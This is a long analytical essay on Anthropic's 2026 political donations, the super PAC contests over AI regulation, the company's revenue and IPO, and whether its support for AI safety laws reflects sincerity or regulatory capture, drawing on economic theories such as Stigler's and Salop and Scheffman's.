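The tracker also shows that the network's super PACs spent $37.6 million across 50 races, including $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. They spent the remaining $8.2 million opposing candidates, essentially all of it against Alex Bores.

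Leading the Future already existed when Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, so the company could foresee an expensive campaign against such laws. The network spent its money on candidates, which could make safety laws less likely to pass and so reduce the safety value, v. But this spending did not take away Anthropic's customers or contracts, so it added little to the political cost unless Anthropic felt obliged to match it.

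### The contest over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assemblyman, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, which covers part of Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Sledge put the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million. Fortune's (2026) total was $27 million, partly because it included other super PACs that favour AI safety.

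By any of these counts, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by a wide margin, and he still lost on 23 June. Leading the Future had kept the sponsor of an AI law out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The network may have cared less about the seat than about how other politicians would react. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to candidates considering taking a position. Their model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent tens of millions of dollars rewarding allies and punishing critics in the 2024 elections.

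If the message was that sponsoring an AI bill brings millions of dollars of hostile advertising, the harm fell on Bores. Legislators face a real political risk when they support regulation, but a company has no seat to lose when it endorses the same bill. Public First was trying to reduce that risk, and Carson promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

### The 2026 primaries and midterms

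Both sides could point to victories in other primaries. An article posted by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, reported that Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and that all but Bores had won. Leading the Future claimed successes in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, according to Fox News. Such records are weak evidence of influence, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway.

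The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries by Sledge's count, then pulled back as the public grew angrier about data centres and jobs. In late October, he calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked what they were building.

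Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, through two of its super PACs, to support the Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate contest. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan reported that most of the Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races, so party probably mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

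AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats during the two-year cycle, and neither side has gained much from it. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Public First's preferred candidate had lost the most expensive race, and voters who dislike data centres don't necessarily support the laws that Anthropic wants.

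### Whether the gifts are evidence of sincerity

A donation is a sunk cost, because the giver doesn't get the money back whether or not it keeps its word. A large gift can therefore be informative, as sunk costs were in Quek's experiment. But his participants got nothing in return for what they spent, while a political donor may expect something.

Andreessen and Horowitz, who fund Leading the Future, together gave more than Anthropic did, and their firm invests in AI startups that would benefit from lighter rules. Fairshake and its donors spent about $200 million in the 2024 elections, and a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, followed. This spending shows that the donors valued the outcome highly, but not whether they valued it for the public's sake or their own. In the signalling test, Anthropic's gifts show that v + g exceeded the cost, but an observer can't distinguish them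 from an ordinary purchase of influence, where g alone exceeded it.

The ban on electoral use makes Anthropic's gifts look somewhat less like an attempt to buy influence. No member of Congress owes a seat to the company's $40 million, so members have less reason to be grateful to Anthropic than to a super PAC donor. But for a time Anthropic let people believe it was paying for campaigns, and politicians who believed this had as much reason to court or fear the company as if it were true.

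The timing of the gifts is better evidence. Anthropic made the first one while negotiating with the Pentagon, about two weeks before Hegseth's deadline. It made the second after the president had banned its products from federal agencies and the Commerce Department had forced its newest models offline. Amodei had told his staff in February that the company's support for regulation was one reason the administration disliked it. A developer that wanted only to repair its relations with Washington would have had good reason to stop giving by July. But a developer that saw the public turning against the AI industry might also have decided it was a good time to support safeguards, whatever officials thought.

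### Revenue and valuation since October 2025

Anthropic's finances changed so quickly that any cost has to be compared with revenue from the same month. The usual measure is annualized revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year. The first figure in the table comes from Amodei's statement, and those for February and June 2026 come from the news aggregator Particle News. Third-quarter revenue comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the registration document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The November values come from *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) and *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026).

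| Date | Annualized revenue | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $7 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | About $14 billion | |
| By June 2026 | $47 billion | About $965 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $67 billion (four times quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion) | |
| 18 November 2026 | | $1.5 trillion, at the offering price |
| 19 November 2026 | | Briefly above $2 trillion, on the first day of trading |

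Funds rarely explain the deals they turn down, so it is not publicly known how many investors stayed away because of Anthropic's politics. Their absence didn't prevent the company from raising money. It closed a $65 billion round three months after the Pentagon dispute. Its public offering then raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic priced the shares above its planned range, and they opened 34% above that price.

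Some observers had expected politics to lower Anthropic's share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a status that the Pentagon dispute had drawn attention to. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed in June, said that Anthropic was hurting itself most by fighting the government, including its future share price. But in September, when alarm about AI safety was again in the news, Primack (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that the company was still likely to go public that year.

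The table provides a rough check for a political discount. Investors valued Anthropic at about 26 times its annualized revenue in October 2025, 21 times in June 2026 and 22 times at the offering price in November. The fall is modest, and investors usually pay a lower multiple as a company gets larger and its growth slows. These multiples could include a political discount, but only one small enough for ordinary changes in growth to mask.

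Going public may make it harder for Anthropic to prioritize safety. The news site SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts could fault Anthropic for being slow and too safe even when it had made the right decision. Shareholders may also be less willing to accept political risk if revenue stops growing.

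### What Anthropic told investors about political risk

Anthropic published its S-1 registration statement on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business. The company acknowledged that its public positions and policy advocacy had attracted "criticism from influential political figures". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the possible consequences as investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff.

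Anthropic also listed its open disputes and risks in Washington. Besides the Pentagon case, these included a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the possible return of the Commerce Department's restrictions, and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It warned that the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand stronger contractual protection.

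*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it had advocated rules that could raise its compliance costs, limit its products or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic added that regulators had used its disclosures as grounds for scrutinizing it more closely than they did less transparent companies. It said it would probably continue its advocacy and its support for political organizations.

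A risk's presence in these warnings is weak evidence that it is likely. Investors can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers include nearly everything that might go wrong. Political hostility also varied. In September Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel", but that month he also had a private dinner with him and invited him to a summit of AI executives.

The S-1 is more useful as dated evidence of what Anthropic expected. If Anthropic backs another law now, it can't plausibly say that it didn't foresee retaliation. But the filing doesn't show what Anthropic expected 13 months earlier, when it endorsed SB 53. And "will likely continue" is a forecast, so Anthropic is still free to change course.

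Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He noted that the company would not slow its development alone. If he was right about the filing, Anthropic presented itself to investors as a more ordinary business than it had to the public. Investors who bought the shares may have expected the company's safety commitments to cost them little.

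### Customers, recruits and public sympathy

Lansing argues that public warnings and support for bills such as SB 53 are good publicity because they make Anthropic look trustworthy to a suspicious public. That is plausible, and such a reputation should become more valuable as suspicion grows. Carson claimed in June that the political risk had shifted from championing AI safety to ignoring the demand for safeguards. The group he runs benefits if donors believe this, but the votes against data centres suggest that public opinion was moving in that direction.

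Albergotti reported in March that supporters wrote encouraging messages in chalk outside Anthropic's headquarters after it refused the Pentagon's terms. He described an outpouring of support, but the evidence for it is anecdotal. The supporters were also applauding the company's stand against surveillance, not its support for AI regulation. An account of what Anthropic gained and lost by supporting AI law should therefore exclude this sympathy if it excludes the government's penalties over military use.

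Anthropic's sales rose over the same months, from about $14 billion a year in February to $47 billion by June. Publicity from the dispute may have helped, though Axios attributed the company's lead mainly to its early focus on business customers, and Particle News reported that demand was already straining its supply of computing power. The February penalties had also prompted worried questions from business customers, so the dispute's net effect on sales could have been positive or negative.

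Even less evidence supports Axios' suggestion that Anthropic's position on regulation helps it recruit. Measuring the effect would require comparing Anthropic's job applications and accepted offers before and after an endorsement with those at rival companies. The growth of Anthropic's staff isn't enough to show the effect, because a company whose revenue is multiplying would hire quickly anyway.

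### The losses as shares of revenue

The $200 million defence agreement covered two years, so it was worth at most about $100 million a year to Anthropic. The judge quoted the company's forecast loss for 2026 only as "multiple billions of dollars", so the table uses $2 billion as the smallest amount that fits and $5 billion as a larger example.

| Item | Amount | Annualized revenue at the time | Share |
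|---|---|---|---|
| Defence agreement, one year | $100 million | $7 billion (October 2025) | 1.4% |
| Defence agreement, one year | $100 million | $14 billion (February 2026) | 0.7% |
| Claimed loss, low reading | $2 billion | $14 billion (February 2026) | 14% |
| Claimed loss, high reading | $5 billion | $14 billion (February 2026) | 36% |
| First gift to Public First Action | $20 million | $14 billion (February 2026) | 0.14% |

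Counting the whole $200 million at once doubles the agreement's share to 2.9% in October and 1.4% in February. Either way, losing the Pentagon as a direct customer was a minor setback. The loss Anthropic forecast was far more serious because it included business from contractors and other companies that might leave to stay on good terms with the government.

Growth soon made even that forecast look small. *Anthropic's S-1*, a review of the public record by the investment site Augment, gives revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz reported that third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than in the previous quarter, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Revenue for the first nine months was therefore roughly $33 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, and the claimed loss would be 4% of that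 on the low reading or 10% on the high one.

Anthropic's two equal gifts to Public First Action were tiny by comparison. The first, in February, equalled about 12 hours of revenue at that month's rate. The second, in July, equalled less than four hours at the latest rate known before the gift. Anthropic therefore gave up a smaller share of its revenue in July, although by then it had more reason to fear the government's reaction.

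### Why growth doesn't prove that the cost was zero

The cost of a dispute is the difference between the revenue a company would have had without it and the revenue it actually had. Anthropic's accounts show only the latter. If annualized revenue would have reached $50 billion by June without government interference, the dispute cost Anthropic $3 billion a year, even though its actual annualized revenue of $47 billion was more than three times February's. Neither Anthropic's complaints nor its growth can show whether it lost that revenue.

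The shortage of computing power further complicates the estimate. When a company has more customers than it can serve, losing one may cost it almost nothing, because another is waiting to take its place. This would have reduced what the government's penalties cost Anthropic in the spring, but it would have helped less once Anthropic had more capacity or demand weakened.

Growth slowed after the June restrictions, from about 140% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. Mowshowitz attributed this to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to OpenAI's, and to customers' problems with how Fable retained data. He also mentioned claims that demand for AI falls in the summer. The forced withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in mid-June could have contributed, but the discovery of a jailbreak had prompted that withdrawal. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that supporting regulation hurt Anthropic's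 business.

### When a large loss is small for the company

Anthropic could easily survive a loss of $2 billion, which would destroy most companies. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion. Its founders might therefore accept such a loss for reasons unrelated to safety or profit, such as pride or dislike of the administration.

A developer that cared only about profit would still compare costs and benefits in dollars. It would refuse to lose $2 billion for a benefit worth $1 billion, even if it could easily absorb the difference. The percentages in the table therefore can't settle whether an insincere developer would have accepted the costs. But they show how easily a private gain could cover some of them, because a good reputation is worth more to a company with more sales.

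At its third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 11%, Anthropic would need about $364 million in extra revenue, or roughly 0.5% of its annualized revenue, to earn back the $40 million it gave in two gifts. If a reputation for safety brought in one more average-sized customer for every 200 it has, the added profit would cover both gifts within a year.

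## Whether regulatory capture explains the same conduct

A company can also profit from a law that weakens its rivals, and Sacks accused Anthropic of backing regulation for that reason. Economists have studied such gains since the 1970s, and their work explains how regulation produces them, which Sacks's original post did not.

### The economics of capture

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. He argued that a powerful industry would want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Industries also use the state to hold back substitutes for their products.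 In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. A retrospective in ProMarket argues that he overclaimed. The economist Sam Peltzman later offered a milder version of the theory. According to a summary on the blog Conversable Economist (2022), he holds that even rules that improve health or safety can reduce competition, because large firms can pay for compliance more easily. His examples are the tests that the Food and Drug Administration requires for new drugs, and the banking rules of 2010, which led many small banks to close. Peltzman's version suits the AI dispute better than Stigler's because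 it recognizes that a safety law may be worth having and still favour the largest companies.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed how a dominant firm can profit from a rule that costs it money. The rule must raise the price at which the firm can sell its current output by more than it raises the firm's average cost. This can happen when the rule raises smaller rivals' costs more, because they then supply less and the price goes up. They also noted that a mandatory product standard might shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Unlike a price war, this strategy doesn't require the firm to lose money first, and it can work even if no rival goes out of business.

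*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists want bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers want the same law because it removes their competition. While reviewing proposed regulations for the White House, Yandle had been surprised to find that companies sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly rules. He later applied the theory in Reason to Altman's call for AI regulation, treating Altman's appeal to the survival of a people or its way of life as the moral argument. In Yandle's original story, the moral and commercial supporters are different people, but a developer that markets itself on safety could be both.

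A careful version of Sacks's charge would combine these ideas without assuming that anyone at Anthropic is lying about the danger. Anthropic already pays for safety testing and disclosure, so a law requiring them costs it little extra, while a newcomer has to build the same programmes. Warnings of catastrophe attract supporters who have no stake in the company. Once an agency exists, the largest developers have the most staff to influence it, and disclosure rules may become a licensing requirement that newcomers struggle to meet.

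### A fixed cost for two firms

Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), mainly for staff who test models and write reports. The table compares a firm with $500 million in revenue to one with $50 billion, which is about what Anthropic is likely to reach in 2026. Before this cost, both have a profit margin of 11%, Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter.

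| | Smaller firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $500 million | $50 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 2% | 0.02% |
| Profit before the law | $55 million | $5.5 billion |
| Profit after the law | $45 million | $5.49 billion |
| Share of profit lost | 18% | 0.18% |

The law takes almost a fifth of the smaller firm's profit but barely affects the larger firm's. If five firms of the smaller size each lost 4% of their sales to the larger firm, it would gain $100 million in revenue and $11 million in profit, and that profit would exceed what the law costs it.

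But a fixed cost doesn't change what the smaller firm spends to serve one more customer, so the firm has no immediate reason to raise its prices and doesn't directly lose customers. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional research on this strategy concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A fixed cost helps the larger firm mainly by leading rivals to leave or stay out of the market, or by reducing the money they have to invest.

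Compliance costs aren't entirely fixed either, because a developer with more models has more to test and report. If the cost rose in proportion to revenue, the larger firm would pay $1 billion and have no advantage.

A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites a more alarming estimate from Harvard Kennedy School researchers, who found that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a startup's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. If revenue stays the same, the startup must already spend 10% of its revenue on compliance, since tripling that amount would lower its margin by 20 percentage points. That may describe a small company facing many state laws at once, but it is weak evidence of how much any one law adds.

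### What SB 53 does to smaller firms

SB 53 spares the smaller firm in the table most of the cost, because the law's main duties apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. A startup that builds products on someone else's model has no duties under the law. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that the law "completely" exempted companies below the threshold. This was a slight overstatement, since a smaller company that trains a frontier model must still protect employees who report dangers.

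The threshold creates a different problem for a company that has just crossed it. With the same margin and compliance cost as in the table, a developer would need revenue of about $591 million to make as much profit as it did at $500 million. That could discourage growth in an ordinary industry, but it matters less where a developer's revenue can multiply within a year.

The main duties in SB 53 fall on Anthropic and its large rivals, most of which had already published safety policies. A developer with a weaker safety programme would have to spend more than Anthropic to comply, but not enough to change which of them wins customers. SB 53 was therefore worth very little to Anthropic as a way of weakening competitors.

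The exemption is less useful as evidence of motive. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so regulation often favours them even when large firms want it. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8%. A company seeking capture might therefore accept an exemption for startups to get a bill passed. However, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047, which a company trying to burden startups would have welcomed. But Anthropic was much smaller in 2024, and a higher threshold would have come closer to exempting it too.

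Critics can reply that thresholds fall over time. Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders fund the campaign against state AI laws, argues more specifically in an a16z interview that a threshold set in computing operations is a "time bomb" that will eventually cover ordinary startups, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. The firm thinks revenue may be a better test. SB 53 uses both, so a startup whose training runs pass the computing threshold takes on only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Legislators could lower that figure, but they could also have passed a law with a low threshold without SB 53. California's own thresholds went up between SB 1047 and SB 53. LawAI expects legislators to have to update such thresholds as technology advances, which could mean raising or lowering them.

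The claim that SB 53 sets a precedent has more support. SB 53 requires disclosure, and Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. By November 2026 Amodei wanted Congress to require audits and let the government block training. The prediction that the company would ask for more was right, and Clark had said in 2025 that a crisis would make "more ambitious things" possible. But the company asked for stricter rules on the largest developers, not for rules on small ones.

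Startups that rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have the best reason to worry. If a later law made developers responsible for what people do with a downloaded model, some developers would stop releasing open-weight models. Startups would then lose a cheap alternative to Claude even if the law explicitly exempted them. Stigler cited butter producers' wish to suppress margarine as an example of an industry wanting to restrict a substitute. Amodei wrote that he wanted rules to "leave room for open-weights models", but he also supported testing them as they approached the frontier. SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing open-weight models, so this objection applies to laws that Congress or a state might pass later.

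### Why companies back rules that cost them money

Research on climate policy shows how common the commercial motive is. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, asked why companies lobbied for limits on carbon emissions that would raise their own costs. Her model has two firms selling the same product. If regulation adds *a* to the first firm's cost per unit and *b* to its rival's, the first firm's profit is

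(M − 2a + b)² / 9,

where M measures the demand for the product. Regulation therefore raises its profit only if *b* is more than twice *a*. With M at 12, the firm earns 16 without regulation. A rule that costs it 1 and its rival 3 raises its profit to about 18.8, but if the rival pays only 1.5, its profit falls to about 14.7. Having slightly lower compliance costs than a rival isn't enough.

Alcoa, an aluminium producer, supported a 2009 bill to cap American carbon emissions. Nearly 70% of its smelting ran on hydroelectric power supplied under long-term contracts. Its competitor Noranda, which depended on a coal-burning utility, lobbied against the bill. Xcel Energy, Colorado's largest electricity provider, opposed a renewable energy standard in 2004, then discovered that the standard hurt its competitors more. Three years later it campaigned for a stricter one. Kennard also found that companies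 were significantly more likely to lobby for the 2009 bill if their competitors expected high costs.

Anthropic's existing safety programme could give it an advantage like the one Alcoa got from its hydroelectric power. The comparison fits SB 53 poorly because the law's costs are small, largely fixed and familiar to Anthropic's main rivals. It would better fit a law that made thorough testing a large part of the cost of every model.

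Even then, low compliance costs would not show that Anthropic's motive was commercial. A developer that worried about catastrophe would have spent heavily on safety before any law required it, and so would find the law cheap to obey. The earlier spending that gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support regulation is also what we would expect from a sincere company. Alcoa's power contracts aren't ambiguous in this way, because an aluminium company has ordinary business reasons to want cheap electricity.

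*How foes become allies* (Vormedal and Meckling, 2023) studies how American energy companies and carmakers changed position on climate policy over three decades. Vormedal and Meckling call a company's support "sincere" when the policy serves its profits, which is nearly the opposite of what the word means in the dispute over Anthropic. Their "strategic" supporters would rather have no law but back a moderate one to avoid something harsher. They expect a company that would profit from reform to stay out of the debate when the political climate is hostile, because speaking up is costly and unlikely to work.

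By that reasoning, a developer that wanted regulation only for profit should have kept quiet in Washington in 2025, but Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium. In California, however, the legislature had already passed one strict bill and might have passed another, so an insincere developer could have endorsed SB 53 to prevent a harsher law. Clark's warning about reactive regulation of nuclear power fits that explanation.

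### Sacks's charge in 2026

According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush their future competitors. Anthropic took both of its positions after that, so it could expect officials to question its motives, which adds a little to the political cost it knowingly accepted.

Sacks later became less certain about those motives. On the 27 March 2026 episode of *All-In*, a podcast he co-hosts, he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need permission from Washington to release models or sell advanced chips. The conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that he allowed that the motive might be ideological. "Regardless", he said, it was a form of regulatory capture because it "creates moats" around the big companies. This claim concerns the effects of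 regulation, in line with Peltzman's theory, and could be true even if the company were completely sincere. In making it, Sacks dropped the part of the original accusation about fear-mongering as a strategy.

The investor Gavin Baker revived the argument on the podcast in August, when he said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". A company spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Baker later thanked another poster on X for setting the record straight, but he thought it significant that serious people in Silicon Valley had believed the story. A second-hand remark that the company denies is poor evidence of its plans. Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI, which he feared was hurting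 the industry.

Amodei replied that regulation could concentrate power or disperse it, depending on the rules. He compared good institutions to courts, which protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He wrote that Anthropic tried to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". As an example, he said it had asked the government to test the most advanced models more rigorously than less advanced ones. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but attributed this to the computing power that strong models need.

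His point about computing power weakens the case for capture. A newcomer that can afford to train a frontier model can also afford to write a safety framework, so disclosure rules add little to the existing barrier to entry. This argument doesn't apply to a law that also covers small companies that adapt existing models cheaply.

Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China moved ahead. In his summary, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks's side thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

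Kahn defended regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably comply more easily, but said the public is still better off with the rules. Regulation sometimes destroys competition, as in Stigler's airline example, but Kahn's restaurants show that it doesn't always. The difference is that anyone who meets the health code may open a restaurant, while the Civil Aeronautics Board could refuse a new airline. SB 53 is closer to the health code, because developers publish their documents without waiting for approval. A government power to block training would be closer to the airline system, and whether it kept out newcomers would depend on the grounds for refusal.

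Amodei proposed such a power on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators inside AI companies. It would also limit how quickly developers could use new models to build their successors. VandeHei and Allen reported that Sacks again called this regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when they sell a single family of models. He said the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses were starting to use.

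Sacks's arithmetic is right, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers can spread the cost of an audit, and a business with twenty small models can't. But Amodei described his proposals as legislation for frontier AI, and in August he had favoured lighter tests for models behind the frontier. If the law exempts small custom models, Sacks's objection fails. The exemption might not last, because safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that users can download and modify.

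### Critics who want regulation

Some of Anthropic's critics think it asks for too little. In September, Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, responded to the first part of Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote, but argued that the proposals all benefited Anthropic, which already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf wrote that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's public offering.

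Karpf's most detailed objection concerned the independent evaluators whom Amodei wanted to place inside AI companies. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf expected evaluators to earn far less than the people they worked beside and eventually to apply for jobs at the company. He thought the arrangement would resemble the relationship between Enron, an energy company, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its fraud. The November proposals partly meet this criticism by making evaluators a legal requirement, but they don't remove the temptation to take a job at the company.

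Other critics distrust the companies' role in writing the rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) argued that AI needs regulation but that the government shouldn't leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law a ruse. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to slow down. An exemption could help developers act more cautiously, but it could also let them compete less.

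These critics and Sacks describe different kinds of capture. Sacks fears that heavy rules will shut out small companies that can't comply, while Karpf worries that large companies will get rules so light they barely have to change. SB 53 fits Karpf's account better. It exempts startups from its main duties and requires little of large developers, and Anthropic endorsed it after legislators had softened it. If self-interest influenced Anthropic's support, the company probably backed the bill because it was mild enough to accept, rather than because it would keep competitors out.

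In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) objected to debating technology executives' character at all, arguing that it suits them when the public discusses their morals instead of regulating their companies. This is a good reason to judge a bill by its text, though motives still affect how far legislators can trust a company's claims.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

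Sincerity and commercial interest can coexist in one company, and Anthropic's strategy depends on combining them. Amodei wrote in November that many recruits had joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asked them to say so to the companies they turned down, in the hope that rivals would copy it. By his own account, a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic recruit, which is a private gain. He also argued that this influence works best when Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. If he is right, commercial success also serves safety, and most of what Anthropic does to succeed is consistent with either motive. Telling the motives apart requires asking whether Anthropic would have backed the same laws for the commercial benefits alone.

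If Anthropic supported a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, that would be strong evidence against regulatory capture. SB 53 is not such a rule, because Anthropic was already doing most of what the law requires. A limit on the pace of development might be, depending on the wording. If the limit applied only to the most advanced models, as Amodei said he preferred, competitors could catch up with the leader. If every developer had to wait equally long between models, the leader would keep its lead. Until Congress writes a law, outsiders can judge only the proposal. Meanwhile, VandeHei and Allen reported that Anthropic had on its own postponed model releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

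Outsiders can also check whether a company keeps supporting regulation as the political penalties for doing so grow. Vormedal and Meckling expect strategic support to turn back into opposition quickly when the political climate changes. Anthropic kept supporting regulation after the February penalties, gave another $20 million in July, and proposed stricter rules in November. This makes it unlikely that the company was only pretending to want regulation to avoid something worse. It could still have been trying to exclude competitors, because a company with that aim would also persist, and excluding them would become more valuable as the market grew. The political climate had also improved by August, when Amodei welcomed reports that the administration would test frontier models before their release.

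The best evidence would come from comparing what Anthropic asks for in public with what it asks for in private. A company that wanted to burden its rivals could publicly praise exemptions for startups while privately asking legislators for narrower ones, or for duties that only its own products already met. Anthropic's endorsements and essays show only its public position, and outsiders can seldom make the comparison because companies usually discuss the wording of bills with legislators and their staff in private.

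## What Anthropic asked for in private: the leaked draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill, giving outsiders a rare chance to compare Anthropic's private requests with its public ones. Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text among lawmakers, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The draft dismayed many people who wanted strict AI laws. It was weaker than a bipartisan bill already before Congress and, in several places, weaker than what Anthropic had publicly proposed four months earlier.

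### Why private requests are a sharper test

A company that backs a strong law in public gains a reputation for responsibility even if the law never passes. It gains much less from asking for the same law in a private meeting. A company that wanted only the reputation could therefore praise strict rules in public and privately ask legislators for looser ones.

The main risk of privately asking for a weaker law is exposure. Suppose the weaker law would save a developer *s*, the request becomes public with probability *q*, and exposure would do *L* of damage to the developer's reputation. An insincere developer makes the request if *s* > *qL*. A sincere developer also cares about the safety that the weaker law gives up, which it values at *d*, so it makes the request only if *s* > *qL* + *d*.

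Let *s* be 3, *L* be 10 and *d* be 4. If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the expected loss from exposure is 2, so the insincere developer asks for the weaker law and the sincere one doesn't. If the chance is 0.5, the expected loss is 5 and neither developer asks for it. Private requests therefore reveal the most about a company's sincerity when the company expects them to stay private.

Anthropic gave its draft in writing to several congressional offices, where leaks are common. A company that knew it was asking for something shameful would probably have been more careful, so whoever sent the draft may not have expected it to embarrass the company.

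A sincere developer might also ask for less than it wants because it thinks only a modest bill can pass. Judging the draft therefore requires comparing it with both Anthropic's public position and what legislators were already willing to sponsor.

### The June 2026 framework

Anthropic published that position on 10 June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure rules such as SB 53 were no longer enough and that the government should be able to block or withdraw frontier models, just as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft.

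Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. At least one independent evaluator would check their work.

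Anthropic offered legislators a set of options for blocking a dangerous model, including fines, a ban on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It also listed safeguards against abuse. One would require the agency to go to court, perhaps letting it act first in an emergency, with a judge able to reverse the order later. Another would require the agency to treat all developers alike.

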